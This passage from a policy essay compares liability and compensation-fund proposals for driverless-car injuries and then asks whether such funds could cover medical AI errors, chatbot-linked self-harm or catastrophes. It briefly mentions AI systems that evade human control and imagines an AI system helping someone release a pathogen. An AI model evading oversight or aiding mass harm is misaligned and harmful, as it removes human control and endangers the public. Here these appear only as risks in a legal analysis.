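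Drivers might take less care if someone else always paid for the people they hit, but Logue replies that the threat of being sued does little to make them careful now. Drivers don't know the details of the law, they probably underestimate the risks, and their insurers pay most claims anyway. In a later article, *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue calls consumers "systematically undeterrable".

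Logue expects carmakers to pass much of the cost to car insurers by contract. Insurers can monitor speed, braking and mileage, and covering more of the losses would give them more reason to charge risky drivers extra. Carmakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so that they could take a car back from someone who stopped paying premiums. Drivers might become more careful than they are today, but only if these arrangements appeared and people accepted the monitoring. Logue called for research into whether the benefits would occur in practice.

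Leaving out pain and suffering also weakens Logue's case. By some estimates he mentions, these losses are more than twice as large as the economic ones, so carmakers would pay for less than a third of the harm their cars cause. A $1,000 safety feature that prevented $500 of medical bills and $1,000 of pain would be worth having, but the carmaker would lose money by fitting it.

He left several practical questions open, including how long a carmaker should remain responsible for a car and how poorer families would afford one. Used cars sold before the law took effect would be much cheaper than new ones because their prices wouldn't include the cost of crashes. That could keep older, more dangerous cars on the road longer.

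### A fund that replaces lawsuits

Abraham and Rabin would make manufacturers responsible only for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, but take most claims out of court. They compare their scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), to workers' compensation, under which injured employees receive limited payments without proving fault and give up the right to sue their employers. Congress would create a national fund, financed by manufacturers, and preempt conflicting state laws.

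The fund would cover bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a driverless vehicle, whether the victim was a passenger, a pedestrian or a cyclist. It wouldn't pay if it could show that the owner's negligence, such as failing to install an update, caused the injury. It also wouldn't pay a cyclist who rode into the back of a car that was stopping properly. Like Pearl's fund, it would exclude property damage.

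Abraham and Rabin suggest these benefits, though they don't regard the amounts as final:

- medical expenses without an overall limit, apart from small charges such as $25 for an office visit
- lost wages up to $1 million, adjusted for inflation
- up to $500,000, set by a schedule, for certain permanent or long-term injuries
- up to $1 million for the heirs of someone who is killed

The pedestrian would submit her claim through the taxi owner's insurer, which would pass it to the fund. She would receive nearly all of her $200,000, and more if her pelvis never healed properly. If the fund denied the claim, an official similar to an administrative law judge would review the decision, and she could then appeal to a federal court on limited grounds.

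In return, she could not sue the manufacturer or its suppliers for ordinary damages, even if the brakes had failed. She could still seek punitive damages for especially bad conduct where state law allowed them. She could also sue outsiders who helped cause the crash, such as a hacker or someone who dropped an object from a bridge. Johnson's complaint that people lose the choice of how to pursue a claim applies strongly here.

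MER charges manufacturers, unlike the no-fault car insurance that twelve states use. Under those states' laws, people injured in a crash normally claim on their own insurance and can sue a negligent driver only if their losses or injuries pass a certain threshold. Insurers can charge bad drivers more, but the owner of a driverless car can't drive it more carefully. A higher premium would make these cars safer only if buyers compared premiums before choosing a car, and manufacturers noticed the lost sales and worked out that safety was the reason. Abraham and Rabin think it makes more sense to charge the manufacturer directly.

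At first, each manufacturer would contribute according to its market share. Once the fund had enough data, it would charge companies according to how many people their cars injured and how badly. If two companies had the same number of cars on the road but one caused twice the payouts, that company would pay about twice as much. These charges would give manufacturers a clearer reason to prevent injuries than Pearl's flat tax does. The fund would also cover crashes in which no one could prove a defect, so companies would have reason to research ways of preventing crashes that are unavoidable today.

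Abraham and Rabin would require manufacturers to join their scheme. They considered letting manufacturers choose which vehicles to enter, but worried that a company facing many design suits would join to save on legal costs instead of fixing its cars. Pearl's voluntary fund has the same problem, though NHTSA could order repairs as a condition of membership.

Ellen Bublick, in a 2018 review for Jotwell, asked how the fund would decide whether the car, the weather or the road had caused a crash. If a driverless car skids on a badly drained bend, the injury arises from its operation, but the manufacturer didn't build the road. Bublick also suggested that regulators could fine companies for each driving error, such as running a red light, instead of charging them for injuries. Companies would then be penalized for dangerous mistakes even when nobody was hurt. California's notices of noncompliance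 already record some of these mistakes, but they don't carry an automatic fine.

Crashes between driverless and ordinary cars are harder to deal with. Abraham and Rabin consider letting injured human drivers sue as they do now, paying them from the fund, or making them buy their own no-fault cover. They see advantages in using the fund, but recognise that manufacturers shouldn't have to compensate someone who drove drunk into a driverless car that did almost nothing to cause the crash.

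MER's biggest drawback for victims is that it might not start for decades. Abraham and Rabin would activate it when about 25% of registered vehicles were Level 4 or 5, because they thought it unfair to put a small number of new vehicles under special rules before their problems were well understood. Pankey puts the number of motor vehicles in the United States at over 275 million, so MER would start at about 69 million Level 4 or 5 vehicles. Even at the 7.4 million sales a year that Pearl used for 2040, reaching that number would take more than nine years. Until then the pedestrian would have to sue, as under Smith's approach.

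Registrations may also be the wrong thing to count. Because robotaxis drive much more than family cars, driverless vehicles could do a quarter of the country's driving long before they made up a quarter of its vehicles. A trigger based on miles driven would start the fund sooner.

### The pedestrian's claim under each scheme

The table assumes that MER has started and that the taxi company has joined Pearl's fund.

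| Scheme | Who pays | What the pedestrian must prove | What she receives | Whether she can sue | What rewards safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | The company, if she wins | A defect or carelessness | Full damages, less her legal costs | Yes | The threat of lawsuits |
| Geistfeld | The company if the system malfunctioned; otherwise she or her insurers | A malfunction, a broken federal rule or another remaining tort claim | Full damages or nothing | Yes, but a claim against the system's basic design fails if it passed the test | The safety test, published premiums and remaining lawsuits |
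| Logue | The carmaker | That her injury arose from the use of its car | $200,000, probably with nothing for pain | Yes, against the carmaker, without proving fault | The carmaker bears the economic cost of every crash |
| Abraham and Rabin | A fund that manufacturers finance | That her injury arose from the car's operation | Nearly $200,000, plus a set sum for lasting injury | Only for punitive damages or against outsiders | Charges that rise with a company's injury record |
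| Pearl | A fund that buyers and sellers finance equally | That the fund covers her crash, but not fault or a defect | $200,000, perhaps with a limited sum for pain | Yes, if she refuses the award | Data sharing, NHTSA's design orders and the remaining threat of lawsuits |

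## How Pearl's work has been used, and what carries over to other AI systems

Pearl's 2019 article doesn't cite Geistfeld, Logue, Abraham or Rabin. Logue's proposal and Abraham and Rabin's MER came out the same year, so she had little chance to respond to them, but Geistfeld had published his proposal in 2017. She often cites Smith, especially on the cost of unpredictable liability, but she uses that point to argue for a fund, while he preferred to leave the problem to the courts at first.

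Student work that Pearl cites had already proposed several parts of her fund. In a 2015 note for the *Northwestern University Law Review*, Carrie Schroll proposed a national insurance fund for autonomous vehicles, run by a new department within NHTSA. Pearl quoted Schroll in support of having NHTSA run the fund. In another student note, Orly Ravid argued that manufacturers and consumers should both pay. Pearl added the comparison with earlier American funds and the data-sharing bargain with manufacturers.

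Schroll's note is also Pearl's source for the 94% in her cost estimate. Pearl cites the same page for the claim that human drivers cause nearly 94% of crashes and the claim that autonomous vehicles will reduce crashes by 94%. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a driverless car can make mistakes that a human driver wouldn't.

### Who has taken up the fund

Buchanan and Myers (2023), insurance lawyers at the firm Covington & Burling, described Pearl's fund alongside MER and Logue's scheme in an article for practising lawyers. They gave the fund one sentence, in which they called it "manufacturer-funded", although buyers would pay half the tax, and misprinted her name as Tracy Pearl Hresko. They praised all three schemes for giving manufacturers a reason to invest in safety, which overstates the incentive from Pearl's tax, because it is flat.

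They also thought all three were "a distant prospect". They cite a survey by the research organisation RAND in which no industry expert thought a national no-fault system was likely to succeed, and only 23% thought a state one was. Most people surveyed expected existing insurance to adapt.

One version of that, which Buchanan and Myers take from the insurer Travelers, would compete with Pearl's fund. The car's insurer would pay the injured person first, then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect had caused the crash. Any dispute about the software would be between two companies that can afford experts, and the injured person would already have been paid. Tesla has sold its own insurance since 2019, and a manufacturer that is also the insurer has no other company to recover the money from. But a pedestrian usually claims on the car owner's liability cover, which pays only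 if the owner is legally responsible. An owner asleep in the back of a driverless car may not be, and Pearl's fund would pay the pedestrian even then.

Johnson used Pearl's proposal as an example of the compensation funds he opposed. Her earlier work on semi-autonomous cars also reached readers outside law reviews. The Regulatory Review's *Addressing the Dangers of Partially Driverless Cars*, published in February 2018, summarised her case for regulating these cars, including two proposals aimed at drivers. States would require drivers to install safety updates within a reasonable time, and could prosecute anyone who disabled the attention warnings and then hurt someone.

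Pearl also presented her proposed fund to AI researchers at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu in January 2019. In December 2020 she gave Oklahoma lawyers a talk on how to compensate people injured by Covid vaccines while protecting the manufacturers, which is the problem the NVICP was meant to solve. The idea has therefore reached scholars, practising lawyers and policy writers, but Congress has not acted on it.

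### The Brookings proposal

The idea of a federal fund came back in April 2025, when Totaro and Raso (2025) proposed in *Navigating the future* that Congress set one up for people injured by autonomous vehicles. In this commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, they thought the timing was good because the new Trump administration wanted to promote driverless cars. The following year's SELF DRIVE Act did not include such a fund.

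Their fund is very close to Pearl's. They use the same precedents (the September 11th fund, the BP fund and the vaccine programme) and make the same argument about unpredictable liability. They acknowledge that others had raised the possibility before, and they call a proposal to have the vehicle safety agency run the fund "compelling". They don't name Pearl in their text, and Schroll had proposed the same administrator four years before her.

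Totaro and Raso describe their proposal as a sketch, and much of it is a list of questions for Congress. Pearl had already answered some of them, such as who should run the fund and what manufacturers should do in return for its protection. Her scheme also leaves others open, such as whether the fund should pay less to a victim who was partly at fault, how it should treat crashes that also involve human drivers, and which of the manufacturers' data the public should see.

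Totaro and Raso's main improvement on Pearl's sales tax is to suggest that manufacturers contribute according to the miles their automated vehicles drive. But a mileage charge would raise very little at first. At a quarter of a cent per mile, roughly what a national driverless fleet would need to pay, Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026 would have raised about $680,000, less than half of what Pearl budgeted for a single death ($1.4 million). An early fund would need a much higher charge or a government loan, and Totaro and Raso ask how much federal money should go in.

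They would also exclude manufacturers that deliberately break safety rules or commit fraud. This has the same drawback for victims as Pearl's plan to expel uncooperative companies. The fund could instead pay people hit by those companies' cars and then recover the money from the companies.

### Pearl on governing AI

Pearl has since written about AI more generally. She presented *Governance in the Absence of Government* at an AI safety law roundtable in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, in April 2025, and the *Dickinson Law Review* has now published it. The risks Pearl mentions range from misinformation and job losses to existential threats from systems that evade human control. She sees broad agreement that AI needs oversight but identifies six barriers to traditional American regulation:

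- technology that changes faster than legislation
- policymakers' limited knowledge of AI
- regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees
- political gridlock
- outdated institutions
- the complexity of AI itself

Most of these problems also apply to the 2019 fund. Congress would have to create it, which gridlock makes unlikely, and NHTSA would need enough expertise to tell companies how to redesign their software. Regulatory capture is a particular danger because the fund would depend on manufacturers choosing to join. An agency that wants to keep a large company in the fund has a reason not to order an expensive repair.

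### Logue's three conditions

Of those who proposed the five vehicle schemes, Logue has most directly extended his to other AI systems. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, dated March 2026, he argues that companies should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, whether or not anyone was at fault. His proposal would cover driverless cars, medical AI and robots, and could make the companies that deploy a system liable, as well as its manufacturer.

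He sets three conditions for this kind of liability. A hospital robot that delivers medicines and sometimes knocks people over shows how they work:

1. The company must be able to reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to the threat of paying. The robot's maker can improve its sensors for every hospital at once.
2. Consumers must be people whom costs don't deter. Patients know little about the robot, and their health insurers don't charge them more for going to a hospital that uses it.
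3. The injuries that remain must be mostly unrelated to one another, so that an insurer can predict the yearly total and the company can include it in the price.

Logue would put the scheme into a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims and pay fixed benefits, including some compensation for non-financial losses, and victims could not bring state tort claims for the same injuries. This is much closer to MER than to his 2019 plan. He also thinks courts could use the three conditions to move gradually towards enterprise liability without waiting for Congress.

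Financial advice fails the third condition. If a market crash cuts the value of 100,000 AI-managed portfolios by 30%, all the clients lose money at once and no insurer can spread the loss. Logue would hold the company to a high standard of care and a duty of loyalty to its clients, but would not make it guarantee their returns. He would make it strictly liable for failing to carry out instructions properly, such as by buying 1,000 shares when a client asked for 100. He treats legal AI similarly.

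Physical injuries can fail the third condition too. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same software, as may all the hospitals that buy a particular diagnostic system. One bad update could injure hundreds of people in a day. Insurers can partly cover this risk by buying insurance of their own, but the price will depend on how many copies of a system could fail together as well as on its average safety record.

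Abraham has not tried to extend MER to all uses of AI either. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm need different rules, with negligence for some, product liability or strict liability for others, and special legislation where that works better.

### Geistfeld's objection and the American Law Institute

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) opposes strict enterprise liability for AI. Many scholars support it because AI decisions are so opaque that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, but Geistfeld argues that these scholars overlook the cost of insuring people twice.

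If a family buys a household robot, for example, the family's health insurance already covers most of the medical bills from an accident. Under enterprise liability, the robot's price would also have to include insurance for those bills. If that added $200 to the price and the extra safety was worth only $50 to the family, the rule would leave them worse off, even though it was meant to protect them. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce injuries, but doubts that this would be worth the cost of the extra insurance.

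Logue would answer that health insurance is part of the problem, because its premiums are the same however dangerous the robot is. Both points can be true, and the size of each effect matters more than the principle. Pearl's fund suggests a partial solution, since it would let motor insurers reclaim what they have already paid a victim. If health insurers could do the same and competition made them lower their premiums, families would pay for less duplicate cover and the manufacturer would still bear the cost of injuries.

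Geistfeld's view matters more than most because he is helping to write what may become the standard American reference on civil liability for AI. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts often follow its summaries of the law. In October 2024 its council approved a project on AI liability, with Geistfeld as the reporter, who drafts the text. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School is now a reporter too.

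The institute normally restates law courts have already made. Geistfeld explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there aren't yet enough AI cases to restate, so the project will set out principles based on existing tort law. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects. One hard question is how to divide responsibility when one company trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a third deploys that product.

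In a May interview described in the law firm Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld compared AI cases to lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, in which courts often have to decide causation from probabilities. Preliminary drafts from the American Law Institute were already influencing legal discussion by then. The institute scheduled a meeting on a further draft for June 26, 2026, but has not published a final text.

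The principles will adapt existing tort law, so they are unlikely to recommend a fund like Pearl's. The University of Oklahoma (2025) announced Pearl's election to the American Law Institute that July, and the institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists her, now at Arizona State University, among the project's participants. The participants also include Smith, Abraham and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The list has more than 200 names and doesn't show what any of them has contributed.

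### Could a fund pay for a medical AI error?

Car crashes suit a compensation fund unusually well. A broken leg is easy to identify, and the car's records usually show what it hit. One company is responsible for the driving, miles are easy to tax, and the tax on thousands of other journeys can cover the cost of most injuries. Medical AI has some of these advantages.

A hospital's software might miss a small tumour on a lung scan, so that doctors find the cancer ten months later, when the patient's chance of surviving has fallen from 70% to 50%. If he dies, nobody can tell whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved him, but a fund could pay for the lost chance. At Pearl's $1.4 million per death, a loss of 20 percentage points would come to $280,000.

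The fund would still have to separate the harm the software caused from the harm the cancer would have caused anyway. The NVICP's table of injuries offers a model. The law could presume that the software was responsible if independent radiologists saw the tumour on the original scan and doctors diagnosed it within a year. This would be much quicker than arguing about how the software worked.

The cost looks manageable. If hospitals ran ten million scans a year and 1,000 patients suffered an error like this one, a charge of $28 per scan would cover the $280 million bill. Congress would need to decide whether the developer or the hospital should pay, but both are easy to identify.

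The bigger difficulty is that radiologists miss tumours too. If patients could collect from a fund after an AI error but had to prove negligence after a human one, hospitals would have a financial reason to keep using humans even where the software was better. Logue's 2019 scheme avoided this problem with cars by covering human drivers as well. A medical fund that did the same would have to cover a large part of ordinary malpractice, a much bigger reform than Pearl had in mind.

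In Europe, a lawsuit over the missed tumour should become easier. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and gives member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. Neither measure would create a fund, and the patient would still have to sue over a defect.

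### Could it pay for self-harm linked to a chatbot?

A compensation fund would work badly for self-harm after conversations with a chatbot, mainly because it is hard to tell which cases the chatbot caused. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10,000 of whom would need hospital treatment for self-harm in a given year even without it, and the chatbot causes another 100 cases. A fund that paid every user who was treated would spend 99% of its money on injuries the chatbot didn't cause.

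To find the other 100, officials would have to read people's private conversations and medical histories and decide what had influenced them. The simple claims process would become something like a trial. A flat charge per user would also do little to make companies more careful, since a company with good safeguards would pay the same rate as one with none.

A lawsuit is slow and painful for a family, but it suits this kind of claim better. The company may have a full record of what the chatbot wrote, and a court can order the company to produce it. The court can then ask whether the company knew about the danger and what it did about it. Causation would still be hard to prove, but the court would at least examine the particular case.

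American bills mostly follow this route. Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* describes the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn or a broken promise about the product. Companies that deploy AI could also be liable if they misused it and hurt someone. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could bring cases in federal court.

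MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm* describes state bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would apply product liability to AI systems. Some states propose making developers and deployers jointly liable. Others would protect companies that follow approved risk management practices, which resembles Geistfeld's plan to excuse carmakers that pass a safety test. The product liability bills would help a bereaved family mainly by settling whether a chatbot counts as a product. The family would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

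### Could it pay for a catastrophe?

A fund of the size Pearl proposed could not pay for a catastrophe. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen that killed 100,000 people, compensation at $1.4 million per death would total $140 billion. Her fund would have raised about $2 billion a year, so it would need 70 years to raise that amount. The injuries would also all happen at once, so Logue's third condition would not be met, and investigators might never establish which company's system had helped.

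Lawsuits wouldn't deter such a disaster properly either. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, however much damage it does, so the other $90 billion of harm gives it no financial reason to spend more on safety.

One response is to make the company pay before anything happens. If it had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $140 billion disaster, a charge equal to the expected harm would be $140 million a year, and the company could lower it by reducing the risk. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past car crashes Pearl could start from. If one expert put the chance at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100, the charge could be anything from $14 million to $1.4 billion a year.

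In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that the most advanced AI needs regulation that gives the government or neutral experts the power to investigate these systems and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt. He defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for tort claims against the companies that develop them. But although he is one of the two people drafting the American Law Institute's principles, he thinks tort liability is inadequate for governing such systems and in some respects "actively perverse".

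Pearl's fund does include something similar, since it would let NHTSA demand data and order design changes. That power could be useful for advanced AI even without a fund for victims. But Pearl would apply it only to companies that chose to join the fund, and a company that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely would gain little from protection against the resulting lawsuits. For AI systems that could cause such harm, the inspections would have to be compulsory.
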